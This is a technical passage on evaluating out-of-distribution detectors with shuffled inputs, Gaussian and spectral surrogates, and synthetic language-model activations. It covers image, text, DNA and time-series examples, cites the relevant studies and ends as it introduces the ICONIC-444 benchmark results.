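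Some detectors also use jigsaws themselves. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) scores an image by how much shuffling its pieces changes its likelihood under PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. The paper tested cutting small images into halves, quarters, four strips and 16 squares, and outlier detection typically worked better with larger pieces. This may be because small pieces add so many seams that the likelihood of every image changes, ID or OOD. *EOOD* (2025) uses jigsaws of four to 16 pieces to choose which part of a network to monitor.

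### Detectors on shuffled pixels

Bitterwolf and colleagues include two kinds of shuffled photograph among their 17 unit tests. The first shuffles the pixels in a new order for each image. The second also blurs the shuffled image, with a width of between 1 and 8 pixels. The widest blur divides the contrast by about 28 and leaves an almost uniform image in the photograph's average colour.

The table gives the percentage of each set that a detector wrongly accepts, on three convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

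| Network and detector | Shuffled pixels | Shuffled and blurred |
|---|---|---|
| BiT: softmax | 81.0 | 93.0 |
| BiT: energy | 72.0 | 86.8 |
| BiT: Mahalanobis, ViM or nearest neighbour | 0 | 0 |
| EfficientNetV2: softmax | 14.2 | 52.2 |
| EfficientNetV2: energy | 27.0 | 57.0 |
| EfficientNetV2: Mahalanobis, ViM or nearest neighbour | 0 | 0 |
| Small ConvNeXt: softmax | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Small ConvNeXt: energy | 9.5 | 7.2 |
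| Small ConvNeXt: Mahalanobis or ViM | 0 | 0 |

The feature-based detectors in the table reject every shuffled image. But on the small ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance and ViM accept every black image, so a tester who used only shuffled photographs would have missed a serious fault.

On BiT, the softmax detector accepts 81.0% of the shuffled photographs but only 51.7% of Rademacher noise and 48.2% of Gaussian noise. None of the three contains any shapes, but the shuffled photographs have the colours of real photographs, which may be why the detector accepts more of them.

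### Breaking one relationship at a time

Shuffling one column of a table leaves every value plausible by itself. In a table of children's ages and heights, shuffling the heights might give a two-year-old a height of 160 cm. Both values are common in the table, so a detector that checks each column separately can't find the error.

For two columns with a correlation of $\rho$, both scaled to unit variance, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a real row is 2. Shuffling one column makes the two values independent, and the average becomes the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$:

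$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If two columns have correlation $\rho$, shuffling one of them raises the mean squared Mahalanobis distance from 2 to $2/(1-\rho^2)$. This is 10.5 for $\rho=0.9$ and 2.7 for $\rho=0.5$. For $\rho=0$ it stays at 2, so shuffling has no effect and the test becomes a null test. Before using a column shuffle, the tester should check that the column is related to at least one other.

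Many shuffled rows remain plausible even when the columns are strongly related, because shuffling often gives one tall child's height to another tall child. If the columns are Gaussian and $\rho=0.9$, a threshold that accepts 95% of real rows also accepts about 54% of shuffled ones. A detector that misses half the shuffled rows may therefore be working properly.

The same method works on images if the tester treats each pixel location as a column. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024) shuffles pixels across images, keeping each at its original location, and uses the result as an OOD baseline for digits and chest X-rays. With digits, the corners stay black and the centre stays bright, but the strokes disappear. According to the paper, the shuffled set has the same likelihood as the original. That is true for each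 location separately, but a model that has learned how pixels form strokes should give the shuffled images a much lower likelihood.

**Keeping pairs in DNA.** Geneticists have long needed shuffles that keep some relationships and destroy others. A simple shuffle of a DNA or RNA sequence keeps the count of each letter but changes how often each pair of adjacent letters appears. In *uShuffle*, which describes software for shuffles that keep such counts, Jiang, Anderson and colleagues (2008) explain that these pairs matter because the stability of a folded RNA molecule depends heavily on how adjacent base pairs stack. They credit Altschul and Erickson (1985) with the first method that keeps the pair counts exactly and makes every sequence with those counts equally likely.

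The method treats a sequence as a walk between letters. Take AATAT, which contains the pairs AA, AT, TA and AT.

1. Draw a point for each letter and an arrow for each pair. A has one arrow to itself and two to T, and T has one arrow to A.
2. For each letter except the one that ends the sequence, choose at random the arrow that the walk will use last. Following these last arrows from any letter must lead to the final letter, or the walk could get stuck. Here, A's last arrow must go to T.
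3. Put each letter's other arrows in random order. A can start with the arrow to itself or with its other arrow to T.
4. Start at the first letter and follow the arrows in that order until none remain.

The walk gives either AATAT or ATAAT, while a simple shuffle of the same letters has ten possible results. The walk always keeps the first and last letters in place, and short sequences may have very few alternatives, so the tester should check how many shuffled copies are identical to the original.

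The second step of the original method was slow because it used trial and error. Jiang and colleagues use a faster procedure based on random walks, and their software can also preserve the counts of triplets or longer runs. A simpler alternative draws each letter based on the one before it, using the pair frequencies of the original sequence, but this preserves the pair counts only on average.

A pair-preserving shuffle can show whether a detector uses anything beyond adjacent pairs. Suppose a detector scores a sequence with a model that predicts each letter from the one before it. If $N_{ab}$ is the number of times $b$ follows $a$, the log-likelihood after the first letter is

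$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\sum_{a,b}N_{ab}\log p(b\mid a).$$

The detector's score depends on letter order only through the pair counts, so a shuffle that preserves those counts leaves the score unchanged and the AUROC is 0.5. A tester can preserve the counts of single letters, then pairs, then triplets, to find the pattern length at which the detector can no longer distinguish shuffled sequences from the originals. The method would also work on words, although most word pairs occur only once in a short text, which leaves little room to rearrange it.

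*Detection of non-coding RNAs on the basis of predicted secondary structure formation* uses shuffled sequences as the standard of normality. Its detector looks for RNA that folds into an unusually stable shape, so it compares the predicted folding energy of a real sequence with the energies of shuffled copies:

$$z=\frac{E_{\text{real}}-\text{average }E_{\text{shuffled}}}{\text{standard deviation of }E_{\text{shuffled}}}.$$

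If the real sequence has an energy of −30 and the shuffled copies average −24 with a standard deviation of 3, then $z=-2$, so the real sequence folds more stably than most of its copies. For single sequences, the paper makes the copies with the Altschul–Erickson method. A simple shuffle would change the pair counts, and part of the gap could come from that change rather than from longer structure.

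### When the label survives

Shuffling an image's pixels leaves a classifier only colour to recognise. Reordered sentences and images cut into shuffled tiles can keep so much recognisable content that a classifier may still give the right answer.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, studied image classifiers that ignore arrangement by design. The simplest version splits an image into $m$ patches, calculates the evidence for each class in each patch, and averages:

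$$f_k(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}g_k(\text{patch}_i).$$

If a network computes its logits by averaging over patches that it processes separately, a jigsaw that moves whole patches leaves every logit unchanged, along with the top probability and the energy. A confidence-based detector on this network therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at separating jigsaws from their original images, however good it is at finding unfamiliar objects.

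Ordinary networks of the time behaved somewhat similarly. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, stayed highly accurate on texturised images, which keep a photograph's local texture but scramble its overall shapes. People found these images hard to recognise. In a masking experiment on several networks, Brendel and Bethge also found little interaction between image features larger than about 30 by 30 pixels.

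In *Localizing Interpretable Multi-scale informative Patches Derived from Media Classification Task* (2020), texturising ImageNet images lowered the accuracy of AnchorNet-I, a classifier that processes each patch independently, from 71.1% to 62.5%. Texturising builds a new image with similar local features instead of moving the original patches, so it changes some detail within the patches as well as their layout. The layout change probably didn't cause the drop, because AnchorNet-I doesn't use layout.

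Later work deliberately uses jigsaws to hide the scene while keeping the label. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) detects AI-generated images with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The label is "real" or "generated", and the detector can identify generated images by small traces of the image generator that survive inside each patch. Among patch widths from 8 to 32 pixels, the best was 16 for one version of CLIP and 14 for another. Larger patches still let the detector rely on the scene, and smaller ones broke up the traces. One sentence in the paper reverses these two effects, but smaller patches must break up more of both the scene and the traces.

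In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran et al. (2023) tested whether out-of-distribution detectors can identify scrambled text. They trained the language model RoBERTa to sort news headlines into seven categories, which it did with 82.4% accuracy. They then pooled the words from all the headlines in each category and redistributed them at random, keeping the number of headlines and the length of each one the same.

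Shuffling words across headlines on the same topic disrupts the text more than reordering the words within a single headline, because it also separates words that appeared in the same headline. A shuffled sports headline contains words from many headlines, but all of them are sports headlines.

They compared eight detectors. The table gives AUROCs for four of them, averaged over five training runs.

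| Detector | ID categories, shuffled | Other categories | Other categories, shuffled | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.590 | 0.742 | 0.805 | 0.951 |
| Energy | 0.601 | 0.776 | 0.849 | 0.987 |
| ViM | 0.607 | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.981 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.676 | 0.801 | 0.887 | 0.996 |

Across the eight detectors, the AUROC on shuffled in-distribution headlines ranged from 0.506 to 0.676. Intact headlines from unfamiliar categories were easier to detect than shuffled headlines from familiar ones. Shuffling the headlines from unfamiliar categories raised the AUROC for every detector, by 0.022 to 0.086.

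Baran and colleagues conclude that these language models still tend to treat text as a bag of words in classification tasks. This is plausible, but part of the effect may come from how many topical words each headline received. If one word in five is topical, a random ten-word headline has about an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of containing none, while nearly every real headline probably has at least one. The classifier might lose confidence on headlines without topical words even if it ignored word order. Reordering the words within each headline would remove this difference.

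A detector that uses the likelihood a language model assigns to a text might do much better on shuffled headlines. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared this likelihood with a classifier's confidence on 14 pairs of datasets. Confidence worked better when the topic or label was new, and likelihood worked better when the style or source changed. Shuffling a headline keeps its topic but breaks its grammar, so a language model should give it a low likelihood. None of the eight detectors that Baran and colleagues tested uses this likelihood.

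### Should a detector flag shuffled data?

Arora and colleagues note that researchers have little consensus on what counts as OOD text, and they ask for an explicit definition in each evaluation. Shuffled data illustrates the disagreement, because a classifier can still label a plainly abnormal input correctly.

Baran and colleagues argue that a detector should flag any broken arrangement, because a person would recognise the shuffled headlines as OOD and a business system shouldn't process them further. In the kind of system they describe, the detector sends unusual documents to a human reviewer, and a page of scrambled words probably indicates a fault in the scanner or text-extraction software. The density-based definition of OOD supports this view, since real headlines are almost never scrambled.

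The other view is that a detector should flag an input only when the model's answer can't be trusted. Photo collages, lists of search terms and rows of product tags are all loosely arranged, but a classifier may handle them well, so sending every one to a reviewer would waste time. On this view, a detector can correctly accept a scrambled sports headline if the classifier still labels it "sports".

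Invented figures show how far the two verdicts can diverge. Suppose a tester scores 1,000 shuffled headlines:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 100 | 120 |
| Detector accepts | 700 | 80 |

If every shuffled headline counts as an anomaly, the detector missed 780 out of 1,000, a very poor result. If only the classifier's wrong answers count, it missed 80 out of 200 and raised 100 false alarms. The classifier is right on 80% of all headlines and about 90% of the accepted ones, so the detector is useful, though far from perfect. Reporting only the AUROC between shuffled and intact inputs hides this second result. If testers also reported the classifier's accuracy on accepted and flagged inputs, readers could apply either standard.

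Shuffling a photograph's pixels usually leaves no recognisable object, so the image is also OOD under the label-based definition, and Bitterwolf and colleagues expect any good detector to catch it. Jigsaws are less clear, because a photograph of a dog cut into four large pieces may still show an intact head, and a person could name the animal at once.

The second view requires the original label to stay correct after the shuffle, which depends on the task. Reordering words rarely changes the topic of a headline, but it can turn a positive review into a negative one, as when "not bad, actually good" becomes "not good, actually bad." For sentiment tasks, the tester can ask people to label a sample of the shuffled inputs and leave out any they disagree on.

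A right answer on shuffled data can also point to a fault in the classifier. A sentiment classifier that gives both of those reviews the same label must be wrong about one of them. To fix this, the classifier has to learn to use word order. Better OOD detection wouldn't help, because both reviews are ordinary sentences that no detector should flag.

The choice between the two views also depends on what else uses the input. A headline classifier may sort scrambled text correctly and then pass it to a program that writes summaries, where the lost word order could seriously degrade the output. The operator of such a system has good reason to flag shuffled text, even if the classifier is right.

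## Samples that match chosen statistics of the real data

The tester generates matched-statistics samples at random so that they share chosen statistics with the real data, such as the mean and covariance. Unlike shuffled inputs, these samples don't reuse parts of real inputs. If the match is accurate and a detector still separates the samples from the real data, its score depends on something beyond those statistics.

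### Surrogate data in time series

The method comes from time-series analysis, where researchers call such samples surrogate data. An irregular series of measurements may come from a chaotic system. It may also be linearly correlated noise, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a random shock. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, described a test for nonlinearity that guards against claiming chaos when linear noise would explain the data just as well:

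1. State a null hypothesis, for example that the series is linear Gaussian noise.
2. Generate many surrogate series that satisfy the null hypothesis and share the observed statistics.
3. Compute one number, such as the error of a nonlinear forecast, for the original and for every surrogate.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the original's number differs significantly from the surrogates' numbers.

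If the null hypothesis is true and there are 19 surrogates, the original is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has the smallest forecast error with probability 1/20, which is the test's significance level. Theiler and colleagues tried the method on simulated chaotic systems and then on measurements of superfluids, brain waves and sunspots.

Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't establish any particular alternative. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) adds that series whose behaviour changes over time trivially fail tests for linearity, whether or not their dynamics are linear.

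The standard way to make a surrogate is phase randomisation. A Fourier transform writes a series of $N$ values as a sum of waves, where the wave with frequency $k$ has an amplitude $A_k$ and a phase $\theta_k$, which sets where its peaks fall. The procedure, as in *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010), is:

1. Compute the Fourier transform, $z_k=A_k e^{i\theta_k}$.
2. Leave $z_0$ alone, which preserves the mean.
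3. For every other frequency below $N/2$, keep $A_k$ and draw a new phase at random between 0 and $2\pi$.
4. Give frequency $N-k$ the same amplitude as frequency $k$ and the opposite phase, so that the result contains only real numbers. If $N$ is even, the value at $N/2$ must also be real.
5. Invert the transform.

The amplitudes determine the autocorrelation (the correlation between values a given number of steps apart), so the surrogate has the same autocorrelation as the original. *Review of Nonlinear Methods and Modelling* concludes that no method based only on the spectrum or the correlation function can distinguish a series from its phase-randomised version.

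A listener can still easily tell a recording from a copy with randomized phases. A recording with 1,024 values might contain a single click of height 1 and silence everywhere else. The sine waves that make up this recording all have the same amplitude, and their peaks coincide at the click. Randomizing their phases spreads the click's energy over the whole recording, producing a faint hiss with a typical value of $1/\sqrt{1024}\approx 0.03$ and a peak of about 0.1.

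To test an OOD detector this way, the tester uses the detector's score as the number in step 3 and compares the scores of real inputs with those of surrogates. An AUROC far from 0.5 means the score depends on something the surrogates leave random. An AUROC of 0.5 is less informative, since the two sets of scores could still differ in spread.

### Four matched samples

| Sample | What it matches | What it leaves random |
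|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with fitted mean and covariance | the mean and variance of each value, and the correlation of each pair | clusters, skew, heavy tails and other nonlinear relationships |
| Noise with a photograph's frequency spectrum | brightness, contrast, and the correlation between pixels at each distance and direction | edges, objects and their positions |
| Permuted photograph, smoothed and rescaled | brightness, contrast and local smoothness | edges, objects and longer-range patterns |
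| Synthesised texture | local patterns at several scales and orientations | the layout of the scene |

**Gaussian samples.** The tester estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real vectors, finds a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top=\Sigma$, and computes $\mu+Lz$, where $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian values. The samples match the estimated mean and covariance, but their distribution can differ from the real one in other ways. For example, a feature that is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation is negative 37% of the time and rarely gets near 10.

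*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) uses this kind of Gaussian as a random baseline for the results of deliberately damaged models, and notes that it destroys discrete clusters. Its second baseline draws at random from the models' 200,000 actual results, which keeps every relationship within a result. A tester can use the same two baselines for a detector, with the second serving as a null test.

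Real activations often have heavier tails than a Gaussian. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) modeled language-model activations with both a Gaussian and a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution when searching for rare outputs. The median tuning loss was 5.12 times higher with the Gaussian than with the Student-t.

**Spectral noise.** Phase randomisation also works on images, using a two-dimensional Fourier transform. Adding the same random phases to the red, green and blue channels preserves the correlations between them. The result usually looks like coloured clouds, because edges form only where waves of many frequencies line up, and randomising the phases breaks that alignment.

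Spectral noise defeats the roughness detectors that catch independent noise so easily. The average squared difference between neighbouring pixels is

$$2\,(\text{variance}-\text{covariance of neighbours}),$$

and the spectrum fixes both terms. Tack and colleagues' pixel-smoothness score should therefore be nearly the same for a photograph and its spectral noise.

The average squared difference between neighbours won't be exactly the same in the noise image as in the original, because the Fourier transform treats the image as one tile of a repeating pattern, so the left edge counts as a neighbour of the right edge. In the illustrative photograph from the earlier sections, this average is about 0.006. If the photograph's opposite edges are unrelated, the pairs across the join have an average squared difference of 0.125. In a 32-by-32 image, one pair in 32 crosses the join, which raises the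 overall average to about 0.010. Phase randomisation spreads this extra roughness over the whole noise image. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* gives the same warning for time series, where the analyst can often trim the recording until its ends nearly match.

**Smoothed permutations.** A plain pixel permutation keeps the colours but is far too rough. Blurring it makes neighbouring pixels similar again, and rescaling restores the contrast that the blur removed. After a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$, pixels $k$ apart have a correlation of

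$$\rho_k=e^{-k^2/(4\sigma^2)}.$$

The tester needs a blur width of about 2.2 pixels to give neighbouring pixels a correlation of 0.95, as in the illustrative photograph. The blur divides the contrast by about 8, so the tester then multiplies each pixel's deviation from the mean by 8. The match holds only at short range. The correlation between pixels ten apart is 0.006, while distant pixels in a photograph can be alike because they belong to the same patch of sky or wall. Blurring also averages many unrelated colours, so it doesn't preserve the original colour values.

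**Synthesised textures.** Portilla and Simoncelli published the standard method in 2000. Their program splits a photograph into bands by scale and orientation, then measures about 700 statistics, including correlations between response strengths at neighbouring positions, scales and orientations. It then repeatedly adjusts an image of random noise until its statistics match the photograph's. The method reproduces the look of gravel, but it turns a street scene into a jumble of fragments with the right local texture.

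The match can become too close on small images. A grey image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, so many different images can satisfy 700 constraints. A 32 by 32 image has only 1,024 values, and a similar number of constraints might force the program to partly reproduce the photograph.

### Why the average Mahalanobis distance can't differ

A Gaussian with matched mean and covariance is a poor test for a Mahalanobis detector that uses a single Gaussian. Let $x$ come from any distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. A single number equals its own trace, and the trace allows the factors to change places, so

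$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\big]=\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top]\big)=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)=d.$$

The average squared distance is $d$ for the real data, the Gaussian samples, and any other distribution with the same mean and covariance. Only the spread and shape of the distribution of squared distances can differ.

With $d=512$, the squared distance of a Gaussian sample is the sum of 512 squared standard Gaussian values. Each has variance 2, so the total has variance 1,024 and a standard deviation of 32. Real features can vary more. Suppose that each real vector is a Gaussian sample multiplied by a random factor $s$, so that some inputs produce stronger activations than others, and that $s^2$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The variance of the squared distance becomes

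$$1.04\,(d^2+2d)-d^2\approx 11{,}550,$$

which is a standard deviation of about 107. If the distances are roughly bell-shaped, a threshold that accepts 95% of real inputs lies near 690. Gaussian samples almost never exceed that, since it is more than five of their standard deviations above the mean. The detector accepts practically all of them, and the AUROC is close to 0.5.

Squared distances can also vary less for real data than for Gaussian samples. If the data has a single feature that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the squared distance from the mean is 1 for every input.

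The same argument applies to any score that is quadratic in the features. For example, ViM's squared residual length has the same average for real vectors and matched samples, although the energy term in its score may still separate the two groups.

The result changes with Lee and colleagues' distance to the nearest class mean. Suppose ten equally common classes have evenly spaced means, each at a squared distance of 100 from the overall mean, as measured with the within-class covariance. A real vector still has an average squared distance of about 512 from its own class mean. A sample from a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together usually lands between them. Its squared distance from a given class mean averages

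$$512+100+100=712,$$

where one 100 comes from the extra variance between classes and the other from the distance of the class mean from the centre. Choosing the nearest of the ten classes reduces the average to about 599. If each class is Gaussian, the AUROC is about 0.94.

In that example, the detector responds to the gaps between classes. Drawing each sample around a randomly chosen class mean, with the within-class covariance, brings the average squared distance back to about 512.

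### Typicality and goodness of fit

As with the all-zero vector in 3,072 dimensions, the densest point of the fitted Gaussian is unlike its samples. At $\mu$ the squared distance is 0, which is 16 standard deviations below the samples' average of 512. The reason is volume. The probability of landing at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to

$$r^{511}\,e^{-r^2/2},$$

where the first factor is the surface area of a sphere in 512 dimensions and the second is the density. The product peaks at $r=\sqrt{511}\approx 22.6$. At half that distance, the density is higher by a factor of about $e^{192}$, but the area is smaller by a factor of about $e^{354}$, so samples practically never fall there.

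A tester can also feed a Mahalanobis detector the average feature vector $\mu$ as a baseline input. The detector will score it as more normal than any real input, for the same reason that likelihood detectors can score blank images as more normal than real ones.

Also flagging unusually small distances would catch $\mu$, but would still miss odd vectors at the usual distance. For example, if all features are rescaled to be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a vector with 22.6 in one place and 0 in the other 511 has a squared distance of about 512, the average for real data, even though one feature is 22.6 standard deviations from its mean.

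The flow-based detector from Bomatter and colleagues avoids this gap because it tests the individual noise values, or latent values, that it computes from an image. Its two statistics work as follows:

- **Normality.** The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the values and compares their cumulative distribution with the Gaussian one. It is large when the mean, variance or shape is wrong.
- **Independence.** The detector computes the power of each frequency in the list of values and divides the standard deviation of the powers by their mean. For independent Gaussian noise, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the ratio is 1.

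The ratio is sensitive to repetition. If a repeating pattern puts 5% of the total power into one frequency and its mirror image, the ratio rises from 1 to about 2.2.

The detector that combined both statistics averaged an AUROC of 0.85 over 19 kinds of image corruption, compared with 0.69 for the typicality test. On JPEG compression, the combined detector scored 0.97 and the typicality test scored 0.44. The combined detector did worst on altered contrast, where it scored 0.60 and the typicality test scored 0.69.

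Surrogates show which changes to the latent values each statistic fails to detect. Shuffling the 3,072 values doesn't change the Anderson–Darling statistic, which depends only on the sorted values, and randomising their phases doesn't change the independence ratio, which depends only on the spectrum. Fresh Gaussian latent values pass both checks about as often as the calibration allows, so the detector will generally accept images generated by its own flow model, including badly formed ones.

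### Synthetic activations in language models

A language model represents each token as a vector of activations, and each layer adds an update to it. An experimenter can replace this vector at one layer with a sample from a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance as real activations, then run the remaining layers as usual. This tests whether the model processes the sample as it would a real activation.

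In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran an early version of the experiment on GPT-2 small, a model with 768 activations per token. They rotated real and synthetic vectors towards random directions and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Around a real activation, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat region an activation plateau, while the synthetic vectors had none.

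Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, also found flatter plateaus around real activations. They fitted their Gaussian to 32,000 activations and made 1,000 perturbations from each kind of starting point.

They then started only from real activations and moved them in small steps towards either another real activation or a Gaussian sample. The model's final-layer activations changed most sharply at step 41.1 on average for real targets and step 52.5 for Gaussian ones, with standard deviations of about 10. If both sets of steps were normally distributed, this gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78.

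The second result, on directions, is less secure than the plateaus. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) noticed that a direction from the starting activation to a target contains the negative of the starting activation, so moving along it partly erases the original input. They built new directions from the difference between two other activations, either both real or both Gaussian, and tested them on about 2 million tokens. The real and Gaussian directions had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 report saying that he was less confident in this second result.

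Giglemiani and colleagues' directions have the same flaw, so their 11-step gap may not reflect a special sensitivity to real activations. The question isn't fully settled, because Lee and Heimersheim perturbed layer 6 and the other two experiments perturbed layer 1. The flaw affects the plateau result less, because that result compares starting points instead of directions.

Giglemiani and colleagues also built synthetic activations from the components of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a few learned directions. Their most careful version controlled how often each component normally occurs and the angles between components. It behaved much like a real activation when used as a target, with an average step of 43.5, but when used as a starting point, its plateau was about as weak as the Gaussian's. A synthetic activation can therefore pass one test and fail another,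 so any claim that it is realistic needs to specify the test.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. Freezing those blocks' outputs removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention blocks had little effect. The plateaus also sharpened with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. A detector that reads activations at the layer where a synthetic vector enters may therefore miss a difference that is clear several layers later.

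*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, comparing 128 real activations with 128 Gaussian ones at selected layers of three newer models. The simplest measure is norm growth, an activation's length after a layer divided by its length before. Real activations generally grow a little, while Gaussian ones shrink at many layers.

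They also drew circles through pairs of activations, passed them through several layers, and measured how much each part stretched. They usually found a strongly stretched region, which they call a velocity barrier, between two real activations, but mostly found none between two Gaussian samples.

| Model | Norm growth, best layer | Norm growth, worst layer | Velocity barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
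| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

The table gives AUROCs for separating real from Gaussian activations. With 128 vectors of each kind, the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.036 under the null, so the AUROCs for the worst layers of Llama and Qwen are indistinguishable from chance. Picking the best of 13 to 15 layers inflates the highest AUROCs slightly, but not enough to explain values above 0.96.

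Finlayson and colleagues also shuffled each coordinate of the activations independently across tokens, which preserves each coordinate's exact distribution but destroys the correlations between coordinates. Norm growth separated these shuffled vectors from real ones better than it separated the Gaussian samples from real ones in 37 of the 41 combinations of model and layer. By this measure, matching the correlations usually imitates real activations better than matching the individual distributions.

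All these experiments concern one token's activation at a time, whereas *Priors in Time* (2025) uses surrogates to study how activations change along a text. One surrogate permutes the token positions. Another takes a table of the similarity between every pair of positions and replaces each entry with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. This keeps the average similarity at each distance but removes any dependence on where in the text the pair occurs.

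### When the match fails

**Too few samples.** The noise in an estimated covariance, which made a Mahalanobis detector fail the null test on held-out data, also affects matched samples. For independent values with variance 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the variances along the estimated principal directions spread over the range

$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\ \text{to}\ \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,$$

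where $n$ is the sample size. With $d=512$ and $n=5{,}000$, they run from 0.46 to 1.74, although every true variance is 1.

Using the same estimated covariance for the detector and the synthetic samples can make the samples look more normal than the real data. Suppose the features are exactly Gaussian and a tester draws Gaussian samples with the detector's covariance. The samples have an average squared distance of 512 because they follow the estimate exactly, while fresh real vectors average about 571. The AUROC is then about 0.12. If the tester estimates the covariance for the samples from separate data, both averages are about 571 and the problem largely disappears.

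Giglemiani and colleagues had 32,000 activations for 768 dimensions, so error in the estimated covariance would raise the average squared distance of fresh vectors by only about 2.5%. Finlayson and colleagues don't state how many activations they used to estimate the covariance. Their activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a sample of fewer than 4,096 would confine the Gaussian vectors to a subspace, and some of the separation could come from that restriction.

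Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, construct a control direction without computing a covariance matrix. They average 30 differences between randomly paired activations, which gives a nearly Gaussian direction with the covariance pattern of the real data. Sampling error remains because the pairs come from a finite pool of 10,000 inputs.

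The Marchenko–Pastur law can also serve as a null model. *EigenTrack* (2025) detects hallucinations and OOD text partly by checking how close the spectrum of a window of activations is to that of pure noise. The paper justifies this by assuming that activations are only weakly correlated across dimensions. But Lee and Heimersheim built their covariance-matched directions because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A departure from the noise spectrum may therefore show only that activations are correlated, as they are for ordinary text.

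Because a network is nonlinear, two sets of images with the same pixel statistics can produce very different features. Suppose an edge filter's response to a photograph is 0 at 99% of positions, 10 at 0.5% and −10 at 0.5%, so the variance is 1. The next unit outputs the amount by which the response exceeds 3, or zero if it doesn't. Its average output on the photograph is $0.005\times 7=0.035$. On spectral noise, the filter's responses also have variance 1 but are roughly Gaussian, so the average output is about 0.0004, some 90 times smaller.

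A feature-based detector could easily flag that noise, but this would be little evidence of how it treats a matched feature vector. The tester should match the statistics at the layer that the hypothesis concerns. However, there may be no image that produces a matched feature vector. An observation delay on the moon lander avoids both problems because each delayed state is a real one.

Spectral noise has roughly Gaussian pixel values, so some fall outside the range of an image file and have to be clipped. For a photograph with mean brightness 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, about 5% fall outside, and clipping them lowers the standard deviation only to 0.24. For a high-contrast photograph with a standard deviation of 0.35, about 15% fall outside, and the standard deviation drops to 0.30. Clipping also creates flat patches of pure black and white with sharp borders, which change the spectrum.

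Time-series researchers faced a similar problem, because most real series aren't Gaussian but phase randomisation makes them nearly so. The amplitude-adjusted method replaces the original values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order, randomises the phases, and rearranges the original values to match the rank order of the result. This restores the exact set of values but disturbs the autocorrelation. *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* found that this adjustment can produce false detections of nonlinearity.

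An iterative version alternates between restoring the spectrum and the values until both nearly match the real data. *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (2011) found that both methods can leave relationships among the phases. The surrogates then keep some of the nonlinear structure they are meant to lack, and the test can make the opposite error of missing real nonlinearity. *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases* (2008) explains that the algorithms constrain the amplitudes and the values but don't control the phases.

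A tester can reduce the contrast of the photograph and the noise equally until almost no pixel values need clipping. The two still match, but some detectors may flag the photograph for its low contrast alone. Whichever repair the tester uses, they should measure the matched statistics again on the final files, after clipping, rounding and resizing.

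## How baseline inputs compare with structured distribution shift

Noise and blank images are not always easier to detect as OOD than unfamiliar objects that resemble the ID data. A detector that can recognise an unfamiliar kind of nut may still fail on a blank frame, so baseline inputs can expose failures that a test on real photographs would miss.

### One benchmark with both kinds of input

Krumpl and colleagues ran the same detectors on both kinds of input in ICONIC-444, their food-sorting dataset of 3.1 million images in 444 classes. They defined four classification tasks, with 7 classes of almond, 12 of wheat, 29 of seeds and kernels, and 324 of food in general. For each task they trained a small convolutional network and a small transformer, three times each from different random seeds. They then tested 22 detectors on four OOD sets:

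- Near-OOD images show foods that are not in the task.
- Far-OOD images show non-food objects, such as glass and stones, falling past the same camera.
- Extreme-OOD images are photographs from four public collections, including ImageNet.
- Synthetic images are the 25 types of baseline input.

The table gives FPR95 and AUROC for seven of the detectors, averaged over tasks, networks and seeds. Adaptive temperature scaling (ATS) uses the average activations in the classifier's intermediate layers to adjust its confidence for each image.

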